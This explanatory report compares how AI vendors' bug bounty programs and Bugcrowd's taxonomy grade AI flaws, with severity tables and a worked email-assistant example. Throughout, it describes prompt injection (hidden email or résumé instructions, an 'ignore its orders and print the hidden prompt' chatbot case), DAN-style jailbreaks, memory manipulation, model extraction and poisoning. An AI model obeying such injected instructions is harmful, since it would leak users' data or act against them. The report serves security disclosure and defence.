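# How AI vendors' bug bounty programs rate AI vulnerabilities

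## Bug bounties and the AI flaws they have to sort

A vulnerability reward program, or bug bounty, is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in its products. The company learns of flaws before criminals exploit them, and the finder usually gets public credit as well as money. Many companies run a vulnerability disclosure program, which gives people who report flaws some protection from lawsuits but doesn't pay them. Since 2023, several large AI developers have opened their bounties to flaws in AI models and the products around them. They have had to decide in writing which kinds of AI misbehavior count as security flaws, how serious each kind is, and how much to pay for it.

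Almost anyone can take part. OpenAI (2023) addressed its first invitation to security researchers, ethical hackers and "technology enthusiasts". Microsoft's first AI bounty was open to individuals aged 14 or older, though minors needed a guardian's permission, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Debuts AI Bug-Bounty Program, Offers $15K* (2023). Some participants earn a substantial income. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000 each, across all its programs and not only the AI one. Google also holds invitation-only hacking events. The first one devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards.

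HackerOne and Bugcrowd host bug bounties for other companies. Anthropic uses HackerOne and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, while Microsoft and Google take reports through their own portals.

### From submission to payment

A report describes the flaw and gives the steps for reproducing it. According to Microsoft's guide for people who report vulnerabilities, its staff first triage the report, checking whether it describes a security vulnerability. This typically takes up to two business days. A report that passes gets a case number and a case manager. Engineers then try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity, which can take from a few days to two weeks.

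Microsoft rates vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Critical and Important cases go to the product's engineers for a fix, while the case manager closes Moderate and Low cases without a fix. The portal marks these closed cases "Complete", the same label it shows for flaws that Microsoft has repaired, so a researcher cannot tell from the status alone whether a flaw was fixed.

A separate bounty team decides the award after the assessment. Under Microsoft's bounty FAQ, only the first eligible report of a flaw earns an award, though a later one may earn a top-up if it adds something new. The first outsider to report a flaw that Microsoft has found internally but not yet fixed still earns an award. Google's AI criteria of October 2023, by contrast, excluded issues the company already knew about. Microsoft requires researchers to keep the details confidential until the fix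 is out. It can pay them before then, normally through Intigriti, an outside firm that handles the transfers. Researchers who cannot use Intigriti can wait one to three months for Microsoft's own payment system.

In programs that HackerOne manages, the platform's own analysts first weed out duplicate and invalid reports, as one of them describes in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. The vendor then confirms the severity. The outcome also affects the researcher's reputation score on the platform. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points, an "informative" one (a common verdict for reports that are out of scope) changes nothing, a "not applicable" one subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten.

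Companies can therefore penalize bad reports. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and warns that it may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable", which deducts five points from the reporter.

### Four kinds of AI flaw

Google counts a flaw as AI-related when interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Most of the flaws these programs have to sort fall into four kinds.

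Prompt injection works because a language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake the material for instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions, for example by telling a customer-service chatbot to ignore its orders and print the hidden prompt its developer wrote. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the model reads on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. NoypiGeeks reports that Google's examples in 2025 included an attack that makes a Google Home device unlock the owner's front door and a malicious prompt that makes an AI summarize someone's emails and send the summary to the attacker.

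Extraction means querying a model to get data out of it or to copy the model itself. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), writing for Microsoft, describe an attacker who has people's names and reconstructs their faces by querying a face-recognition system. They also describe model stealing, in which an attacker sends enough legitimate queries to build a working copy of a model and can then use it to rehearse further attacks offline.

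In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's training. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an attacker who submits a legitimate antivirus program to a malware database. A detector trained on that database learns to treat the program as malicious, and customers' machines stop running it.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safety rules forbid. The best-known early jailbreaks were the "DAN" ("do anything now") prompts, in which a user told ChatGPT to play a character with no restrictions and asked that character for the forbidden answer. A jailbreak typed by the user is also a direct prompt injection, so a bounty program can use either name, depending on whether it classifies flaws by method or by result.

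### Why rules for software bugs fit them badly

The CVE program, the international catalog of known software flaws, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some attacks on AI systems already meet that definition. For example, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure. Flaws in the model's behavior are harder to classify.

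One difficulty is that an AI flaw may have no simple fix. A developer who learns that a web form passes database commands straight to the database can correct the form's code. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training, so there may be no line of code to correct. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists retraining the model, changing its architecture, and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to useful features and need protections against exploitation at scale. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty, it excluded model safety issues on similar grounds, arguing that they do not fit a bug bounty well.

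The same prompt can also work once and fail on the next try, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Cattell and colleagues add that users expect models to make mistakes. One missed email is not a flaw worth reporting in a spam filter, and even thousands of misses may only require an update to the training data, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Many companies also update models without showing users which version they have, so a triage team may be testing a different model from the one the researcher broke.

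Vendors have responded with reproducibility rules. OpenAI (2026) requires that an injection against a user's AI agent succeed at least 50% of the time. Triage teams can apply this test, but it is a poor measure of danger, since an attacker who can send the same email to ten thousand people needs an injection to work only one time in twenty to reach many of them.

Many manipulated answers are visible only to the person who manipulated them. Microsoft's classification puts those cases out of scope and assigns higher severity when the answer reaches other users or is used in a decision about them. This rule makes sense for a security team that protects customers from attackers. It is less useful when a user gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot, because the people at risk may never have used the product.

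### The programs, 2019 to 2026

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) date the earliest mention of AI they found in a vendor's disclosure policy to December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Microsoft instead addressed AI flaws in November 2019, in a supplement by Marshall and colleagues to its bug bar, the table that assigns severity ratings to kinds of flaw. The supplement covered attacks such as poisoning and model stealing. It was a reference for triage and offered no rewards.

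ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led vendors to move faster. OpenAI announced its first bounty on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 for conventional security flaws. Jailbreaks and false answers were out of scope. In August 2023, Microsoft added three AI categories to its bug bar, for attacks on a model's responses, its training, and the secrecy of its data and weights. On October 12, Microsoft (2023) opened a bounty for the AI features of its Bing search engine, with awards up to $15,000. On October 26, Google (2023) extended its existing bounty by publishing criteria for AI flaws, and linked the move to voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July.

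Two years later, Google launched a separate bug bounty program for AI. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced it on October 6, 2025. By then, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports under the older rules. The new program put security flaws and abuse issues in one set of reward tables, and Google asked people to report harmful content through the feedback button inside each product.

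OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, alongside its existing security program. The new program accepts some issues that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", including hijacked AI agents, but still excludes jailbreaks. By the launch, the security program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

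Anthropic, by contrast, started with an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its models. It later offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden questions. On May 7, 2026, it replaced its older disclosure program with a public bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to send them to a separate email address.

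In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In November, OpenAI raised its top reward, for exceptional critical findings, to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

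### A survey of 264 vendors

These few companies are unusual. The study by Piao and colleagues, revised in January 2026, covered the field as a whole. They took 264 companies from nine of market-research firm Gartner's AI product categories and searched for each one's reporting policy in standard security files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site. They then coded every passage about AI and traced how the policies had changed over time. Two coders working separately on 100 passages agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

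Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program, and the remaining 21 gave only a contact address. Across the full sample, 48 companies (18%) explicitly addressed AI security. The share was higher among companies that build models, at 48%.

The acceptance rates for each class of flaw are the study's most quotable figures, but they have a much smaller base. Each rate is a percentage of the mentions of that class in the 48 policies that discuss AI.

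| Class of flaw | Mentions accepting it | Mentions excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

So the 90% for model extraction means nine of ten mentions, from at most nine of the 264 companies, or about 3%. If one policy changed, the figure would move by ten points. The ordering is more reliable than the percentages, and it follows a pattern. When a policy described a flaw by the security goal it breaks, such as access to another customer's data, 91% of mentions were acceptances. Piao and colleagues see this as an argument that AI flaws need no special treatment, since a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker went through a database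 or a chatbot. As a counterargument, they cite companies that send AI reports to separate channels because those companies doubt that anyone can fix the model directly.

The programs were similarly split on rewards. Only 33 published rewards that applied to AI flaws, and 20 of those used the same scale as for ordinary bugs. Of the other 13, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

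A policy that doesn't mention AI is only weak evidence that the vendor will reject reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no AI terms in its policy, yet it patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Piao and colleagues also had no access to private programs, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google's dedicated program, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's public bounty existed.

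## How a severity table is built

A company that accepts reports of AI flaws has to grade very different findings consistently. It cannot take the grades from a standard list, because researchers have proposed many lists and the industry has not settled on one. Piao and colleagues had to draw on 13 published taxonomies for the preprint of their survey, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

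The larger vendors have therefore written tables of their own. None of them prints a step-by-step procedure, but a triager who applies the tables has to answer most of these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the program cover the product? When it examines harmful content, for example, Microsoft looks mainly at finished AI services and not at experimental or internal ones.
2. Does the program accept this kind of flaw? Microsoft (2023) explained that feeding a model irrelevant information is not a vulnerability, while injecting a command that makes it do a completely different task is.
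3. Whom does the flaw harm? A user who tricks a chatbot in a private conversation may have harmed nobody else.
4. How much does the victim have to do? An attack that works as soon as an email arrives is worse than one that needs the victim to click a link.
5. How sensitive is the data? Customers' card numbers matter more than a draft press release.
6. How important is the product? The same flaw reaches more people in a search engine than in a little-used tool.

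If the program doesn't cover the product or the kind of flaw, the report earns nothing. Vendors use the other answers to set the grade, but they differ in which ones they use.

### Two scales in one bug bar

Microsoft's AI bug bar, in its version of June 2026, has two categories of security flaw and grades them on different scales.

Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response to a request without changing the model itself. It includes prompt injection and input perturbation, in which the attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it. Microsoft rates either flaw Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name without the victim doing anything (a "zero-click" attack), and Important if the victim has to click at least once. Microsoft assigns no severity to an attack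 that only influences the model's output, and it assesses harmful or false content separately.

This scale is easy to apply but coarse. A flaw counts as Important whether the victim has to open one link or click through four warnings, although far fewer people would fall for the second attack.

Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that query a model to learn about its training data, its weights or other users' inputs. The triager first checks whether the attacker can be confident enough in the result. Guessing only slightly better than chance whether a patient's file was in the training data doesn't count as a vulnerability. Microsoft doesn't publish a numerical threshold. If a finding passes this check, its grade depends on the kind of attack and the sensitivity of the data, and clicks don't affect it.

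The same loss can get different grades on the two scales. If an attacker uses a zero-click prompt injection to obtain a customer's confidential messages to an AI assistant, the flaw is Critical. If the attacker obtains them by querying the model, the flaw is at most Important. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that an attacker who sends a malicious email can choose the victim, while one who queries a model may have to take whatever it reveals.

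### How sensitive is the data?

The AI bug bar sorts data by sensitivity into four classes, which Microsoft defines in a separate bug bar for its online services. The definitions and examples below come from the April 2026 version.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Disclosure, alteration or loss would cause significant business harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens |
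| Confidential | Disclosure, alteration or loss would cause moderate business harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Zip codes not tied to a person, real-time location data |
| Public | Data meant for the public | Open-source code, announced financial reports |

In the online services bug bar, exposure of Highly Confidential data is Critical and exposure of Confidential data is Important for all ten kinds of flaw listed. With a few exceptions, exposure of General data is Moderate and exposure of Public data is Low.

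The AI bug bar uses the data classes differently from the older table. It always gives Highly Confidential and Confidential data the same grade, which ranges from Moderate to Critical depending on the attack. Only theft of the model itself can be rated Critical. Researchers who know the older table therefore can't predict an AI rating from the data class alone.

The classes also measure harm to a business, though Microsoft counts harm to its customers as part of that. As a result, real-time location data is in the General class, even though a stalker could do serious damage with it. If an attacker got a model to reveal another user's location, a triager could treat it as General data and rate the flaw Low, or as customer data and rate it Important. Microsoft reserves the right to make exceptions in such cases. Researchers often can't know how Microsoft has classified the training data they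 have extracted, so they can't tell in advance what a finding is worth.

Under both bug bars, Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but neither specifies how much this can change a rating. A triager can therefore assign a different rating from the listed one, and a researcher who disagrees has no written standard to appeal to.

Red Hat, which sells business software based on Linux, uses a single severity scale for the AI models it supplies. It separates Critical from Important in almost the same way as Microsoft. Both ratings cover flaws that expose other users' data or let the attacker act for them, and the choice between the ratings depends on whether the victim has to take part. Red Hat rates a flaw as Moderate if attackers can use it to steal other users' data "from the model". The same leak could fit this description or the one for the higher ratings, since a stolen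 conversation is another user's data wherever the attacker found it. Microsoft avoids this overlap by using separate categories for attacks on a response and attacks that infer hidden data. Red Hat also says a rating will not change if someone later publishes a working exploit, because the scale measures the flaw and not the current threat.

### Ranking flaws by their result

Google ranks AI flaws by what the attacker achieves. The program it opened in October 2025 has eight categories, coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The table below draws on descriptions in SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine.

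| Code | Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| S2 | Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval |
| A1 | Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a "user-generated content" warning |
| A2 | Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters |
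| A3 | Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to a victim's AI environment, such as what an assistant remembers |
| A4 | Access control bypass | Gets data from resources that should be closed to the attacker |
| A5 | Unauthorized use | Turns on server-side features without permission |
| A6 | Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else |

Prompt injection has no row of its own. A triager classifies an injection by its result, so a hidden instruction counts as a rogue action if it deletes the victim's files and as data exfiltration if it sends them to the attacker.

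This reverses the approach of Google's first AI criteria, which were arranged by technique and specified when each technique was in scope (Google, 2023). An input that made a model misclassify something was in scope if an attacker could use it to reliably fool a security control, such as a malware filter, and out of scope if it offered no plausible way to harm Google or its users. Unlike a table arranged by technique, one arranged by result doesn't need a new row when someone invents a new attack, as long as the attack has one of the eight listed results.

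The category is only part of Google's assessment. The company also sorts its AI products into three tiers, which affect the size of the reward:

- Flagship products are the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, Google's office suite.
- Standard products include AI Studio, where developers experiment with Google's models, the coding agent Jules, and the less central Workspace applications.
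- The "other" tier holds the remaining AI features in Google products, with some exceptions.

Microsoft's AI bug bar has no product tiers, so a zero-click data theft is Critical in any product it covers. Google's tiers are a rough substitute for counting the people at risk, and they can be a poor guide to damage. A flaw in a coding agent with access to a company's source code may do more damage than one in a popular search feature, even though the agent is in a lower tier.

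### Security issues and abuse issues

The S and A in Google's codes appear to stand for security and abuse. Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. The remedy is therefore to limit misuse, rather than to close a loophole as with a security flaw.

In ordinary software, security flaws are fairly easy to distinguish from abuse. A bug that lets a stranger read someone's email is a security flaw, while a spammer who sends thousands of calendar invitations is abusing a feature. The distinction is harder to draw for an AI assistant that is supposed to read email and act on what it finds, because an attacker can exploit that ability by sending it a malicious email. The attack resembles abuse because the assistant's features are working as designed, but it also gives a stranger control of someone else's account,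 as a security flaw might.

Google used to handle AI-related abuse through a separate program, so researchers had to work out which rules applied to a finding. TechRadar quotes Parsons and Bennett of Google admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that its handling of abuse issues had caused confusion. Under the combined table, a single panel judges both kinds of issue, and researchers no longer lose out by choosing the wrong label.

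Google's ranking still reflects the old division between security and abuse, since every abuse category is below both security categories. Model theft, which Google classes as abuse, therefore ranks surprisingly low, in fourth place. Microsoft reserves its highest grade in inferential information disclosure for the theft of confidential weights. Such a theft harms the company more than any individual user, and Google's two highest categories are about damage to users.

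OpenAI handles the two kinds of issue in separate security and safety programs. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, teams from both programs triage the reports and can move them from one program to the other. This protects a researcher who picks the wrong program, provided the teams agree on where the report belongs.

Red Hat has the strictest rule. If a model's unexpected behavior doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, Red Hat classifies it as a safety issue rather than a vulnerability. Microsoft is less strict and investigates harmful content that it considers in scope, but doesn't give it a severity rating.

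### Default priorities for each kind of attack

Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounties, starts from the kind of attack. Its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, in use since 2016, is a public list that assigns each class of flaw a default priority. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* defines the five levels:

- P1 (critical) flaws let an ordinary user become an administrator, let an attacker run code remotely, or allow financial theft and similar damage.
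- P2 (high) flaws affect the security of the software and the processes it supports.
- P3 (medium) flaws affect several users and need little or no action by them.
- P4 (low) flaws affect single users and need their participation or other significant preconditions.
- P5 (informational) flaws are not exploitable, or the customer accepts them as a business risk.

Bugcrowd added AI attacks to the list in version 1.12, on December 18, 2023. According to its *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing*, prompt injection, training data poisoning and unsafe handling of a model's output received P1. Output handling is unsafe when another program trusts the output and, for example, runs malicious code it contains. "Excessive agency", meaning that a model has more permissions or freedom than its owner intended, received P2. Prompts that overload or crash an application are rated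 "Varies", which leaves the priority to the triager.

In July 2024, Bugcrowd added eight kinds of bias, all marked "Varies". One is representation bias, which Bugcrowd describes as training data that leaves out or underrepresents groups the model is meant to serve. This flaw doesn't require an attacker, so calling it a vulnerability uses the term much more broadly than Microsoft's security categories do.

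These were still the AI entries in version 1.15.1 (March 2025), according to the change log in Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*. Bugcrowd has revised the list several times since. The notes for the August 2025 and March 2026 versions in its *Changelogs* (2026) mention cloud security and CVSS but not AI. The notes in its *VRT Update (1.19.1)* mostly concern flaws in company networks.

Default priorities help companies that have never graded an AI flaw, and they tell researchers roughly what to expect. But how dangerous a technique is depends on the product. Prompt injection can empty an inbox if the model has access to email, but it can only produce inappropriate text if the model has no tools or private data. Bugcrowd's description of prompt injection also includes the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that users type into their own chats. These rarely give anyone administrator access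 or let them steal money, so they don't fit Bugcrowd's definition of P1.

A reasonable argument for starting high is that a flaw in a model can trigger one in the surrounding application, and vice versa, as pointed out by Ads Dawson, a security engineer at the AI company Cohere whose work inspired the entries. A P1 default makes triagers look for such consequences before dismissing a report. But it also encourages researchers to claim P1 for harmless tricks, and triagers then have to argue for a lower rating.

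It is unclear how much OpenAI relies on these priorities. SecurityWeek reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's safety program runs on Bugcrowd under the rules of its security program, with several additions, but a program can use the platform without adopting every default. OpenAI can't be applying the 2023 entry for prompt injection unchanged, because that entry gives P1 to jailbreaks and OpenAI excludes them. Its list of accepted issues is closer to Google's approach, since it focuses on results such as stolen data and harmful actions by AI agents.

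### CVSS and its limits

The security industry already has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on eight properties. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take part. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three are the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

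Take an email with hidden instructions that make an assistant send the victim's inbox to an attacker. The attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no privileges, and causes a high loss of confidentiality but no other damage. If the harm stays within one component, the formula adds an impact value and an exploitability value:

- Without a click, the score is 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5, which CVSS calls High.
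- With a click, exploitability falls to 2.8 and the score to 6.5 after rounding up, which is Medium.

Microsoft's bug bar makes the same distinction but rates the two cases Critical and Important. The CVSS scores also depend on whether the triager decides that the harm spread from the assistant to a separate email system. If it did, the scores rise to 8.6 and 7.4, which is about as large a change as the click makes. This is difficult to judge when the product is an AI system, because two competent people could disagree about where an assistant ends and the email system begins.

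CVSS has other gaps for AI vulnerabilities. It offers only two values for attack complexity, low and high, so it can't distinguish a prompt injection that works half the time from one that works one time in fifty. A jailbreak that gives weapon-making instructions to the person who typed it scores 0, unless the triager counts the forbidden answer as a loss of integrity.

A bounty program also has to decide which products are in scope and which matter most to the company. CVSS was never meant to cover those decisions, but a vendor's own table can include them. However, ratings from different vendors aren't comparable. Microsoft's "Important" has no fixed equivalent among Google's categories or Bugcrowd's priorities, whereas two CVSS scores at least come from the same formula.

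The two approaches can be used together. Bugcrowd has long offered a tool that converts its priorities to CVSS, and since March 2026 it has been able to suggest CVSS inputs automatically for customers who want them. The conversion saves time, but a suggestion based on the class of flaw contains no more information about the particular product than the default priority did.

The table below compares the schemes by the question that does most to set the grade.

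| Scheme | Leading question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, inference manipulation | Can the attacker reach another user's data or act for that user? | How often the attack works, and harm to people who don't use the product |
| Microsoft, inferential information disclosure | How sensitive is the data? | How many people's data leaks, and personal harm from data in a low class |
| Google's AI program | What did the attack achieve? | Harm outside the eight categories |
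| Bugcrowd's taxonomy (March 2025) | What kind of attack is it? | Whether the attack can do damage in this product |
| CVSS 3.1 | How hard is the attack, and which security property does it break? | Harmful content, and the odds of success |

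## Prompt injection

Bugcrowd's list gives prompt injection the highest default priority, whatever the product. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI instead rate each case by what the attacker achieved and whom it harmed, so the same technique can be rated Critical in an email assistant and get no rating in a simple chatbot.

The model's permissions limit the harm an injection can do. Injections that only change an answer are fairly easy to find, and a vendor that accepted all of them would spend much of its time reviewing reports of odd answers.

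Smaller programs also distinguish injections by their effects. 0din, Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in other companies' AI products, lists a "write violation" when the attacker changes or deletes data through an application, and an "execute violation" when the attacker runs commands or acts on outside systems. Anthropic excludes issues with "model content and responses" from its public program, which presumably rules out an injection that only changes an answer. But Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub all paid for Comment and Control, an injection attack that stole access keys from AI agents used in software development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

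### When injected text becomes a flaw

In August 2023, Microsoft called this kind of flaw "command injection" instead of the more common "prompt injection" to make clear that being able to put text into a model's prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. Anyone who can send an email can, by design, put text in front of an email assistant. Under Microsoft's definition, there is a flaw only when the text substantially changes what the model does. The term was also meant to cover instructions in other forms, such as a specially made image.

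By June 2026, Microsoft had returned to the name "prompt injection" and narrowed the definition. The unintended output now has to result in "a specific security impact". Microsoft rates the severity of only two impacts: stealing another user's data and performing privileged actions on another user's behalf.

The words "another user" exclude most cases in which people manipulate their own chatbots. Someone who gets an assistant to reveal their own files gains nothing. In 2023, Microsoft told researchers to report such cases through the product's feedback channel, like any other non-security bug.

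A direct injection can still fit Microsoft's description of a Critical flaw. For example, if a shop's chatbot can look up any customer's orders, an attacker could type a prompt that makes it show a stranger's home address. The stranger is the victim and doesn't have to do anything for the attack to work.

In 2023, Microsoft said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response or if someone used it to make decisions affecting those users. Its 2026 table gives no severity to an attack that only influences the output, regardless of who reads it. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a résumé telling an AI screening tool to rank it first. This harms the other applicants, but the attacker hasn't stolen any data, and it is doubtful that ranking a résumé counts as a privileged action. Microsoft would have taken this attack seriously under its 2023 reasoning,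 but a triager following the 2026 table would probably leave it unrated.

The triager could still treat the rigged ranking as a content-related issue, but the ranking fits Microsoft's content categories poorly. "Information Integrity" is about deceiving the public, and "Fairness" is about unequal treatment of demographic groups. Google's October 2023 criteria covered the case because they accepted injections into any tool whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users".

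### Altered images and other inputs

Input perturbation, also known as an adversarial example or model evasion, misleads a model without giving it any instructions. In the standard example, an image classifier misclassifies a picture with slightly altered pixels that a person would still recognize.

In 2023, Microsoft required a clear change to a valid input that consistently produced a wrong output and had a demonstrable security impact, so finding a picture that a classifier got wrong wasn't enough. Consistency is easier to show with a classifier than with a chatbot, because many classifiers always give the same answer to the same input. Google defined these attacks by their "deterministic, but highly unexpected output".

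Microsoft's 2026 grades for these attacks are the same as for prompt injection, and they work well in some cases. For example, an attacker who alters a photograph so that a face-recognition login accepts it as somebody else can act in that person's name without their help, and the flaw is rated Critical.

The grades work less well for systems that filter or detect things. For example, an attacker might alter a malicious file so that an AI scanner passes it as safe. That mistake doesn't itself steal data or perform an action for anyone, although it may let the attacker do both later. Read literally, Microsoft's table gives it no severity. Google's 2023 criteria covered it because they included reliable ways of fooling a security control.

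Google's 2025 categories don't clearly cover attacks that fool a scanner. But Google also accepts other security and abuse issues at its discretion, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Google's line between direct and indirect injection

News reports about Google's AI program appear to contradict each other on prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among the out-of-scope issues. heise online's *Google* reports that prompt injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account.

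The two reports are about different kinds of injection. Google excludes direct injection, in which users manipulate the answers in their own sessions, because it considers this a content issue. It accepts indirect injection when it leads to one of the results it pays for. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats Google's two best-known examples, unlocking a door, which is a rogue action, and emailing a summary, which is data exfiltration.

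Attacks delivered the same way can also fall into different categories. heise online mentions a manipulated calendar entry that opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off, which Google counts as an unauthorized action. If the calendar entry instead makes a lasting change to what the victim's assistant remembers, the flaw could count as context manipulation, four places lower on Google's list. Because a false memory can cause an unauthorized action a week later, researchers have a good reason to demonstrate the resulting action and not just the change in memory.

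Google's 2023 criteria required a prompt injection that changed a victim's account to be invisible to the victim. Microsoft considers whether the victim has to click when it grades prompt injections, and doesn't mention visibility. Both tests roughly measure whether the victim had a chance to stop the attack, since a person who sees strange instructions in an email may become suspicious, and a person who has to click may decide not to.

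### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 accepts reports of prompt injection if a third party's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing websites or sending messages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and connectors that link ChatGPT to other services among the products covered.

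OpenAI requires the attack to be reproducible at least half the time. It doesn't explain this figure in its announcement, but a high threshold has practical benefits. A triager has to see an attack work before passing it to engineers. If an attack works half the time, five tries give a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 5% of the time, the triager needs 59 tries for a 95% chance. Checking a fix for such an unreliable attack is just as laborious, because a few failed attempts prove little when the attack usually failed anyway. The threshold also discourages people from submitting a single strange transcript that nobody can reproduce.

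An attack that rarely succeeds can still be disastrous when it does. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold "far too high of a burden" for this reason, and gives the example of terrorists who need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That example doesn't apply to this threshold, which is for attacks on other people's agents, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the program anyway. But the same concern applies to agents, since a single successful attack could expose a company's confidential merger plans.

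Attackers can also try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an injection works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends 14 emails to the same person has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts may not be independent, since a filter that blocks an email once may block every copy. Fourteen strange emails might also alert the victim. But an attacker can vary the wording and spread the emails over several months.

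The 50% threshold may be less strict than it looks. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's detailed rules accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher proves that the success was not a "one-off fluke". An attack that works 20% of the time on a valuable target might therefore still qualify, but the announcement mentions only the 50% requirement, which could discourage researchers from reporting such an attack.

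Even the 50% figure is hard to apply to attacks that succeed about half the time. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts count. If a triager tries an attack ten times and its true success rate is exactly 50%, there is a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. The rate can also change if OpenAI updates the model between the researcher's test and the triager's.

A fixed threshold is a reasonable way for a small team to decide which reports to examine first, but a poor way to decide which flaws matter, because it ignores how much harm an attack does. Google's older abuse program considered both the impact and the probability of an attack when setting rewards. A similar approach would let OpenAI accept a rare attack with severe consequences and reject a reliable one that does almost no harm.

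### One email under three sets of rules

Suppose an attacker sends an email to an employee whose AI assistant can read the inbox, answer questions about it, and change account settings. The email looks like an ordinary newsletter but contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The table shows how the three vendors would probably classify the flaw, depending on what happens next. Each classification assumes that the assistant is the vendor's own product and that its bug bounty program covers it.

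| What the hidden instructions cause | Microsoft (June 2026) | Google (October 2025) | OpenAI (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd reply and nothing else | No severity; at most a content-related issue | Not eligible | Out of scope |
| A leak of private emails after the employee clicks a link | Important | Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) | Accepted if it works at least 50% of the time |
| A leak of private emails with no click | Critical | Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) | Accepted if it works at least 50% of the time |
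| An unauthorized change to the account | Critical with no click, Important with a click | Rogue action (S1), if it has a clear security impact | Accepted if it is harmful and works at least 50% of the time |

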